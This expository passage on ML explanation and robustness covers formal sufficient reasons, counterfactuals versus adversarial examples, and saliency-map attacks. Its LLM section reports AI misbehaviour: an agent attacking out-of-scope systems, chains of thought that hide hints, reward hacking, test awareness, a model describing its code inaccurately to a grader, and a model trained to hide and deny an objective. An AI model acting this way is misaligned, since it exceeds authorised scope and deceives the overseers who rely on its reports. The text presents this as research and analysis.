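They demonstrated this on a network that told handwritten 5s from 6s. They took an image of a 5, made every pixel black or white, and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel, and one counterexample, in which the whole patch was white. The network therefore classified the image as a 5 if any pixel in the patch was black, and as a 6 if all were white.

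### The explanation depends on the permitted changes

If only one of the patient's features may change, the set $\{2,3\}$ can no longer flip the output, because that takes two changes. This leaves $\{1\}$ as the only contrastive set. The only sufficient reason is also $\{1\}$, since changing either age or confusion alone doesn't flip the output while oxygen stays low. The rule and the patient are the same as before, but the explanation no longer includes age or confusion.

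Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define sufficient reasons for any such budget. The set $S$ must satisfy

$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{whenever } \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

They prove that the duality still holds. If $S$ is empty, the formula means that the model is robust at $v$. A model that withstands every permitted change therefore has an empty explanation, because no feature has to stay fixed.

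A larger budget can make the explanation longer. In one of their examples, fixing either of two features is enough if each can move by up to 0.5, but both must stay fixed if each can move by up to 1.

### One robustness query per feature

Their algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether any permitted change to the free features can alter the output. If it can, the algorithm fixes the latest feature again. If it can't, that feature stays free. For the patient above, the steps are:

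| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the output flip, if any number may change? | Can it flip, if only one may change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | Yes, so fix 1 again | Yes, so fix 1 again |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | No, so leave 2 free | No, so leave 2 free |
| 3 | 1 | Yes, so fix 3 again | No, so leave 3 free |
| Sufficient reason | | $\{1,3\}$ | $\{1\}$ |

With no limit on the number of changes, taking the features in the opposite order gives $\{1,2\}$ instead. Each run of the algorithm finds one sufficient reason, which may not be the smallest. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends using the duality to find the smallest one, by first computing the contrastive sets and then finding the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each. This is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

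A "no" in the table requires a proof, not just a failed attack, and a verifier can run out of time before it proves anything. If the verifier times out, Huang and Marques-Silva fix the feature again to be safe. The final set of features still guarantees the output, but it may include unnecessary ones.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five input features and 300 ReLUs, which are units that replace negative values with zero. Earlier methods could explain networks with only about 20 ReLUs. They explained three random inputs per network, each at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1. Each explanation took between 1.5 seconds and 4.8 hours. At the larger budget, about a fifth of the runs included a query that reached the 80-minute time limit. The explanation was empty for nearly half of the inputs at the smaller budget and for under a quarter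 at the larger one.

### How far has this scaled?

Image classifiers are much harder to explain this way, because every pixel needs a query and the networks are larger. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier work could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, or with few inputs. Its method is faster because it reuses results from one query in the next. On a network with 100 ReLUs, explaining the classification of a CIFAR-10 picture took 14 seconds, compared with 198 seconds for an earlier search strategy.

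They also tried networks trained to be provably robust, with up to 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. They limited each query to 60 seconds and at first used the standard rule, which fixes a pixel again when time runs out. On the largest network, the explanation of a handwritten digit contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. But the verifier hadn't found any change that altered the answer, so all 452 were included only because it had run out of time.

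They instead leave an unresolved pixel free and record it separately. Later queries can change it together with other pixels, which makes it easier to find a change that flips the answer. The explanation consists of the decisive pixels, for which the verifier found such a change, and the unresolved ones.

| ReLUs | Images | Standard rule: pixels | Standard rule: time | New rule: decisive pixels | New rule: unresolved pixels | New rule: time |
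|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | 248 | 45 minutes | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 461 | 2.5 hours | 210 | 252 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | Digits | 452 | 4.0 hours | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 731 | 7.1 hours | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. The new rule is faster and more informative, but a list of several hundred pixels is still hard for a person to use. The researchers describe even their largest network as small compared with those in many real applications. They tested only images, and expect the method would need substantial changes to work on text.

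Two papers from 2026 reduce the computation needed in other ways. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) discards irrelevant features without having to choose an order for testing them. Its explanations were smaller and quicker to compute than those of VeriX+, an earlier method, on medium and large networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature, much like the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. This structure cuts the number of queries from at least one per feature to roughly the logarithm of the number of features. Even so, according to the paper, verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

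### Is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

A contrastive set names the features to change but not their new values. A counterfactual explanation gives the values too, as when a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance from the original input $x$. They increase $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Attack programs can solve the same problem, and Wachter and colleagues call the smallest change that fools an image classifier "a counterfactual by a different name".

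They do see a difference in how researchers measure distance. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas an applicant needs a few understandable changes. They therefore divide the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies and add up the results, which favours solutions that alter only a few features. They also want $x'$ to describe something that could exist, but an attacked image often lies slightly outside the set of real photographs.

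Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give identical results. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest step to a target score $s$ is

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With $s = 0$, the DeepFool attack takes the same step. In the earlier example with $w = (3,4)$ and $x = (2,1)$, the step is $-\tfrac{10}{25}(3,4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$, so both methods reach the nearest point on the decision boundary.

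Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on records of people's incomes and of criminal defendants. For each method, they ranked the features by how much the method changed them. When a counterfactual method and an attack used the same general approach, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.90 to 1.00. For most pairs with different approaches, it was between 0.63 and 0.86.

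This similarity comes partly from the set-up. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including ones that a person can't change, such as age. They also used straight-line distance throughout, rather than a measure that favours changing few features. These choices removed two of the constraints that normally make counterfactuals useful to an applicant.

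#### Does the new answer have to be wrong?

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the two differ by definition, even if the same program can find both. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake. An image of a 3 would still have a counterfactual, perhaps a similar-looking image of a real 9.

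In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. She might instead discover that claiming two extra pets on the form gets the loan approved. Both changes reverse the decision, but claiming extra pets gives the bank no good reason to lend.

Freiesleben also sees a less important difference, in how close the altered input must be to the original. An attack can succeed with any input that is close enough, but a counterfactual should be as close as possible. Otherwise it may include a needless change, such as a different gender, which the applicant would mistake for part of the reason for the decision.

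Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They attribute the difference in explanatory value to what the features mean, since a person can understand a change in income but not a change in thousands of pixels. Freiesleben objects that researchers also attack models that use tabular data with meaningful features, and that some image counterfactuals make sense to people.

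The perfect classifier is a convincing argument that the definitions differ, but in practice it may be impossible to tell which kind of input a search has found. The bank would be right to lend to the same applicant at a higher income if she would repay, but nobody can observe repayment for an application that doesn't exist. The search only checks that the model's output changes, so someone must judge separately whether the change is justified.

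#### From one example to a guarantee

A single counterfactual describes only some of the model's behaviour. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove race was irrelevant to the decision. A complete list of contrastive sets would give stronger evidence, because if a feature appears in none of them, changing it is never necessary to flip the output for that person. But the list can be extremely long, and it could still include a feature that race influences, such as postcode.

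*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses sufficient reasons to extend a counterfactual to a range of inputs. For example, the rule $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ outputs 0 at $(1,0,0)$, and changing $x_2$ to 1 changes the output to 1. At the new point $(1,1,0)$, the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a sufficient reason for the output 1, so the explanation is that if $x_2$ became 1 and $x_1$ stayed at 1, the output would be 1 whatever the value of $x_3$. In experiments on neural networks and collections of decision trees, these explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that find a single altered input.

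### What the duality leaves out

A sufficient reason can reveal that a classifier depends on a feature that never varies in the test data, because a verifier considers every permitted input. Take the compromised X-ray classifier, with the score $x_1 - 3v$. For an image with a hazy patch and no scanner border, fixing the patch alone doesn't guarantee the answer, because adding a border would flip it. The sufficient reason must therefore include the absence of the border, even though the border's Shapley value, computed from the test images, was zero. For the reliable classifier, the hazy patch alone is a sufficient reason.

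The permitted inputs may also include combinations that never occur in reality. A sufficient reason for a bank model's decision might include the applicant's age only because the decision would change for a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Restricting the inputs to realistic ones would remove such features from the explanation, but someone would first have to specify which inputs are realistic.

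Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets depend only on the model's outputs, so they are identical for the lookup table and the shared rule for clock arithmetic, which compute the same outputs in different ways.

The duality also does not show whether a reason is a good one. Under the one-line rule on the X-ray marker, the marker is the only sufficient reason for every positive report. A verifier can prove that this explanation is correct and minimal, but not that the rule is safe to use.

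## Does an explanation itself have to be robust?

A sufficient reason comes with a proof that it holds for every permitted change to the input. Saliency maps and most other common explanations have no such proof, and they can change a lot when almost nothing else has. Researchers may call an explanation "robust" if it stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, when someone uses another explanation method, or when developers retrain the model. An explanation can meet one of these three requirements and fail the others, and there are good reasons to doubt that it should always meet them.

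### When the input barely changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability as the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of scores that a method gives to the features of input $x$. A low value of the measure means the explanation is stable near $x$. No single value is ideal, so the measure is used to compare methods.

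Suppose a hospital gives each pneumonia patient two danger scores between 0 and 1, $x_1$ for breathing and $x_2$ for a blood test, and takes the larger as the patient's risk:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

If the explanation is the gradient, it is $(1, 0)$ for a patient whose breathing score is higher and $(0, 1)$ for one whose blood score is higher. Take two patients with scores of $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$. Both have a risk of 0.51, but the explanation switches from breathing alone to the blood test alone. The ratio for this pair is

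$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{0.01\sqrt{2}} = 100,$$

and pairs that are closer together give even higher ratios, without limit. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its ratio is 0.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found similar jumps in trained models. They tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers on altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a small neural network. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a dog that would most alter the explanation. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the saliency map changed greatly.

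Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned this search into an attack. Their program looks for the perturbation that changes the saliency map most without changing the predicted class or altering any pixel by more than a set amount. On a photograph of a truck, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. They also attacked a method that lists the most influential training images. After a tiny change to a picture of a sunflower, the network classified it as a sunflower with even higher confidence, but the list now contained roses.

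Random noise also changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by eight brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, and only the deliberate attacks moved the highlighted area far.

#### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map would look like. They altered a picture of a dog until its saliency map matched the map of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost constant. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output, their program minimises

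$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, so people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Their account of the cause starts from the set of all inputs that give the same output, which forms a surface. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. On a flat surface it points the same way everywhere, but on a sharply curved one a short step can turn it a long way. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction between two points on the surface is at most

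$$|\lambda_{\max}| \times d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance between the points along the surface. For the hospital's rule, the patients with a risk of 0.51 lie on two straight lines that meet in a right-angled corner at $(0.51, 0.51)$. The two patients are on either side of that corner. Networks built from ReLUs have many such corners, where the curvature is infinite.

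Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation from a copy of the network with its corners rounded off. This restored the original maps of attacked images and made new attacks harder. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on SmoothGrad's stability ratio. This limit falls as the noise increases and rises with the size of the model's gradients. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two patients' explanations become about $(0.53, 0.47)$ and $(0.47, 0.53)$, and their stability ratio falls from 100 to about 6.

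### When someone uses another method

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most of them judged conflict by whether the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

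The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods on tabular data, news text and photographs. The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. For most pairs of methods on the news text, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same rank in both explanations. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

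Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. Take the linear score $3x_1 + x_2$ for the input $(0.1, 2)$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks the first feature higher. Another method, Gradient×Input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value and gives $(0.3, 2)$, which ranks the second higher. Changing the first feature would affect the score more than an equal change in the second, but the second contributed more to this input's score. Krishna and colleagues found consistently strong disagreement between these two methods on records of criminal defendants.

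A user who doesn't know that the methods measure different things may just pick one. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### When the model changes

If a hospital retrains its X-ray classifier and the accuracy stays the same, doctors may expect the same explanations as before. That is reasonable only if the new network works in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that were about equally accurate but not equally robust. A method that gave the same explanation for all 50 could hide why their robustness differed.

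Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for the opposite fault, an explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, did change. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random.

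Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the dog or the bird, but it can't help find a fault in the network. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after several layers were randomized, but the signs of their scores no longer matched the originals.

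In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but were no more accurate than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

#### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images caused some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps of a random network and a trained one could both highlight it correctly. They built tasks where the correct map differed from the one a random network would give. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the relevant object for the trained network but both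 objects for the random one, so it passed the sanity check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. The test usually scores a method by how similar its maps are before and after randomisation, and lower is better. They prove that maps of pure random noise score very low because two noise maps have nothing in common, so noisy methods gain an advantage unrelated to the model. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of each image and recorded how the output changed, Guided Backprop predicted the changes better than plain gradients did.

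These objections leave intact the basic principle that an explanation must depend on the model it explains, which Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method, and failing it on one set of images isn't enough to reject the method. In the later experiment with planted shortcuts, Guided Backprop again gave similar maps for faulty and normal models, which is a practical reason for caution.

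### Should a faithful explanation stay the same?

Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the saliency methods for the changes they found. Each map correctly showed the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the maps differed because that sensitivity differed between images. In the simpler case of the hospital's rule, breathing alone determines the first patient's risk and the blood test alone determines the second's, so a method that gave both patients the same explanation would be wrong for at least one of them.

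Requiring stability can therefore reward unfaithful explanations. A method that gives every patient the same list of scores has a stability ratio of 0, the best possible, but provides no information about the model.

Part of an explanation's instability may come from the model's output. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) limits the change in an explanation to

$$L_E \times L \times \|\delta\|,$$

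where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input, and $L_E$ is the fastest rate at which the explanation can change with the output. The paper proves that some models and methods reach this limit exactly. But the formula assumes that the explanation changes only because the output does. The two patients have the same risk and opposite explanations, so the formula doesn't cover a gradient.

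This also affects how to read the report in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) that most explanation methods are unstable even when the model is robust. The hospital's risk score is robust, since changing each danger score by 0.01 can't change the risk by more than 0.01, but such a change can still switch the reasons given for the score.

#### The case for stable explanations

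People need to act on explanations, which is impossible if the explanations keep changing. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map for an indistinguishable image would have highlighted a different spot, the doctor has little reason to trust either map. Cresswell adds that users may expect a prediction to have only one explanation, so unstable explanations can make them doubt all explanations.

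Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation must be robust depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for a fault may need to see every influence on the output, including background noise that affects the result for one image but not the next. Someone using the model to learn about a disease needs to know which features it uses consistently. They suggest that, for this second purpose, the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

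Others argue that stability is evidence of faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that without stability, several conflicting explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that a finding is more likely to reflect the model's reasoning if different methods reproduce it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) argues mathematically, using an explanation's worst error at predicting the model's response over all inputs near the original. This error can't be small if the explanation changes much faster than the model does.

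#### Faithful to how large a change?

The two sides disagree partly because they have different sizes of change in mind. Take the patient with scores of $(0.51, 0.50)$, and use each explanation to predict what happens to the risk if one score changes by 0.1:

| Change | Actual change in risk | Prediction from the gradient, $(1, 0)$ | Prediction from the smoothed version, $(0.53, 0.47)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
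| Breathing score up 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.053 |
| Breathing score down 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.053 |
| Blood score up 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.047 |
| Blood score down 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.047 |

The gradient is exactly right twice and wrong by 0.09 twice. The smoothed explanation is never exactly right, but its error is always less than 0.05. For changes of less than 0.01, the gradient is always right, while the smoothed explanation is always wrong. So smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to the model at this exact point but more faithful, on the whole, to the model's behaviour nearby.

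Published results also differ on whether stabilising an explanation makes it less faithful. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence that smoothing gradients makes them less faithful. The stabilising method in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but greatly raised it on measures that allow for small perturbations. The same paper proposed those measures, so they may favour its method.

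### Choosing a balance

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user decide how much faithfulness to give up for stability. In a simple version of their method, the explanations $w_n$ for a set of inputs $x_n$ are the ones that minimise

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} \|w_n - w_m\|^2.$$

The first sum penalises explanations that differ from the gradient, and the second penalises differences between explanations. For the hospital's two patients, weights of $\lambda_F = 0.8$ and $\lambda_R = 0.2$ give the explanations $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. Equal weights give $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, and putting all the weight on stability gives both patients the same explanation.

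An advantage of setting the weights openly is that smoothing doesn't always buy stability. Tadesse and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on a function that adds up the cubes of its inputs. More noise made the explanations less faithful without making them any more alike. The reason is that the gradient for each input is $3x^2$, and averaging it over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

$$3x^2 + 3\sigma^2.$$

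Every explanation moves away from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences between them stay as they were.

Only a linear model completely avoids the trade-off between faithful and stable explanations. For other models, Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which the best balance depended on the task. People did better with faithful explanations when checking whether a model broke a rule, and with stable ones when predicting its output on new cases.

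### Two recent proposals

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that auditors examine each explanation method separately before they count agreement between methods as evidence. Each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases, and the same must hold for similar and different models. Agreement then helps only if the methods have different weaknesses and are all used to explain the same thing.

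These criteria rule out uninformative explanations. A constant explanation fails because it doesn't distinguish between cases, random noise fails because it differs between similar cases, and an edge detector fails because it ignores the model. Because the criteria require a common goal, they don't require a gradient to match Gradient×Input. They also allow for some unstable models, because a "case" includes the output as well as the input. If a tiny change to an X-ray flips the diagnosis, the two images can count as different cases, and the explanation should change.

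But the criteria don't settle the conflict between stability and faithfulness. The hospital's two patients have almost the same scores and exactly the same risk, so they count as similar cases. The gradient then fails the criteria because it describes the rule correctly at both points. Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to be set for each use, and they accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether methods that meet the criteria are right more often.

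#### An average of stability and fidelity

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine the two properties into a single Trust Score:

$$T = 0.5R + 0.5F.$$

$R$ is the explanation's stability under random noise, and $F$ is its fidelity, meaning whether the features it ranks highest really affect the output. They tested the score on models that predict malnutrition levels from 253 regional records in Madagascar. These are four of the results, with fidelity averaged over tests that removed between 3 and 82 of the 83 features:

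| Model and explanation method | Stability | Fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the most stable explanations. But for some records, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. The stability formula didn't work when every score was zero, so the researchers added the same tiny number to each score. If the noisy copies of a record also get all zeros, their scores match the original's and the explanation counts as perfectly stable.

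Fidelity didn't reveal the problem either. It was 0.620 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82, and an all-zero explanation has no top features to remove. The formula also seems to be inverted. As printed, it is 1 minus the relative change in the output after the top features are removed, so an explanation scores a perfect 1 if removing them changes nothing. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a high score as proof that the features matter. They call LIME's top three features for the neural network "genuinely important" because they scored 0.984, but under the printed formula that score means removing them changed the output by only about 1.6%.

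Even with a corrected formula, an average can hide a failure in either property. An explanation that scores 1.0 for stability and 0.6 for fidelity gets 0.8, the same as one that scores 0.8 for both. A completely unfaithful explanation can get 0.5 if it never changes. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, and they advise caution when a model fits its training data too closely. Setting a separate minimum for each property would prevent a high score for one from offsetting a low score for the other. This might still miss the empty explanations, which an auditor could find more easily by counting them.

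## How do the two questions apply to large language models?

A large language model is a function with fixed parameters, like the X-ray classifier, but its output is text. For a prompt $x$, it gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

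Robustness is harder to measure in large language models because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and differently worded answers can be equally good. Testers therefore estimate how often the answers are acceptable, and they need a person or another model to grade them. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, also receives the results of its actions as input, so an early mistake changes all its later inputs.

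When people ask a large language model to explain an answer, the reply is more output from the same function, and it may not describe how the function produced the first answer. Being able to ask makes explanation look easier than it may be.

### Rewording, irrelevant detail and long inputs

Testers can't tell from the size of a change to a text whether it is harmless, so they make changes that shouldn't affect how well a model performs. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed.

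Accuracy fell much further when the problems included a sentence with no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The added sentence said that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Such additions lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model.

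The layout of a prompt and the position of information in it also affected accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changes in spacing and punctuation could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, by up to 76 points. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues placed the document that held the answer at different points in a long prompt. Models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents.

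These results are now dated. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so adding an irrelevant detail about kiwis to a maths problem is no longer much of a test. But wording and position still affect how recent models behave. Anthropic replayed parts of a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked systems outside the exercise, and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own activity after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns in 40%. It never stopped without the reminder. The reminder was the same each time, and moving it back by three turns is a small change in a run of more than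 1,800 actions.

Hostile prompts are a different kind of change. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. But Mythos 5 also behaved worst in the incidents described below, where nobody was attacking it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in the document. But it refused less often than any other model in the comparison when users themselves asked for help with malicious tasks. "Robust to hostile prompts" is therefore as vague as "robust" was for the classifier unless it specifies who writes the prompts.

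### When a model gives its own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation of the answer, but it only sometimes is one. To test whether it is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased the prompts they gave to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user offered a wrong guess at the answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning problem, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported an answer in line with the bias, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave reasons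 why the wrong answer was supposedly correct.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a file of metadata that contained the answer. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and estimated

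$$P(\text{the reasoning mentions using the hint} \mid \text{the hint changed the answer}).$$

Averaged over six kinds of hint, this disclosure rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The disclosure rate was lower on harder questions.

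In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in environments with a planted flaw that gave a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

Both studies depend on a robustness test. The researchers had to change the prompt and watch the answer change, because nobody could have told from a single answer that the hint mattered. DeGrave and colleagues similarly swapped the markers on X-rays to check their saliency maps.

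Such low rates may not generalise to harder tasks. A hint is easy to use, and a model can use it without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue that when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to do part of the computation in the written text, so a reader can learn a good deal from it. This is a fair objection to treating 25% as the faithfulness of chains of thought in general. The text can still be incomplete, though, because a model may write out a long calculation in full without giving its reason for choosing that calculation.

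More recent evidence is less clear-cut because researchers did not plant the influences. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often treated its situation as a test or reasoned about how someone would grade it, and that its text did not always mention this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study based on a few days' work, the outside tester peralice (2026) examined runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating. The model's description of its solutions suggested that the grader was wrong, but the code used different numbers from those in the description, which showed that the grader was right.

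### An objective that ordinary behaviour didn't show

Access to a model's internals becomes more valuable if neither its answers nor its stated reasons can be trusted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

When developers train a chatbot, a separate program called the reward model scores its answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 strange preferences of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to satisfy some of the preferences and to deny that it was doing so. The finished model also satisfied preferences that it had only read about, so it had learned a general objective of satisfying the reward model's preferences, not just a list of habits.

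Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

Ordinary behaviour revealed little because most of the answers were normal, and the exceptions were harmless and seemingly unrelated. Chocolate in a savoury recipe is strange, but a benchmark wouldn't count it as an error, and nothing about it suggests that it shares a cause with an oddity in computer code. Direct questions didn't help either, because the model had been trained to answer them with denials. The oddities were visible, unlike behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, but the fourth team didn't know the reason they had in common.

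The successful teams combined several tools. They provoked the model into revealing answers, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations, the list of numbers $h$ that the layer computes, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

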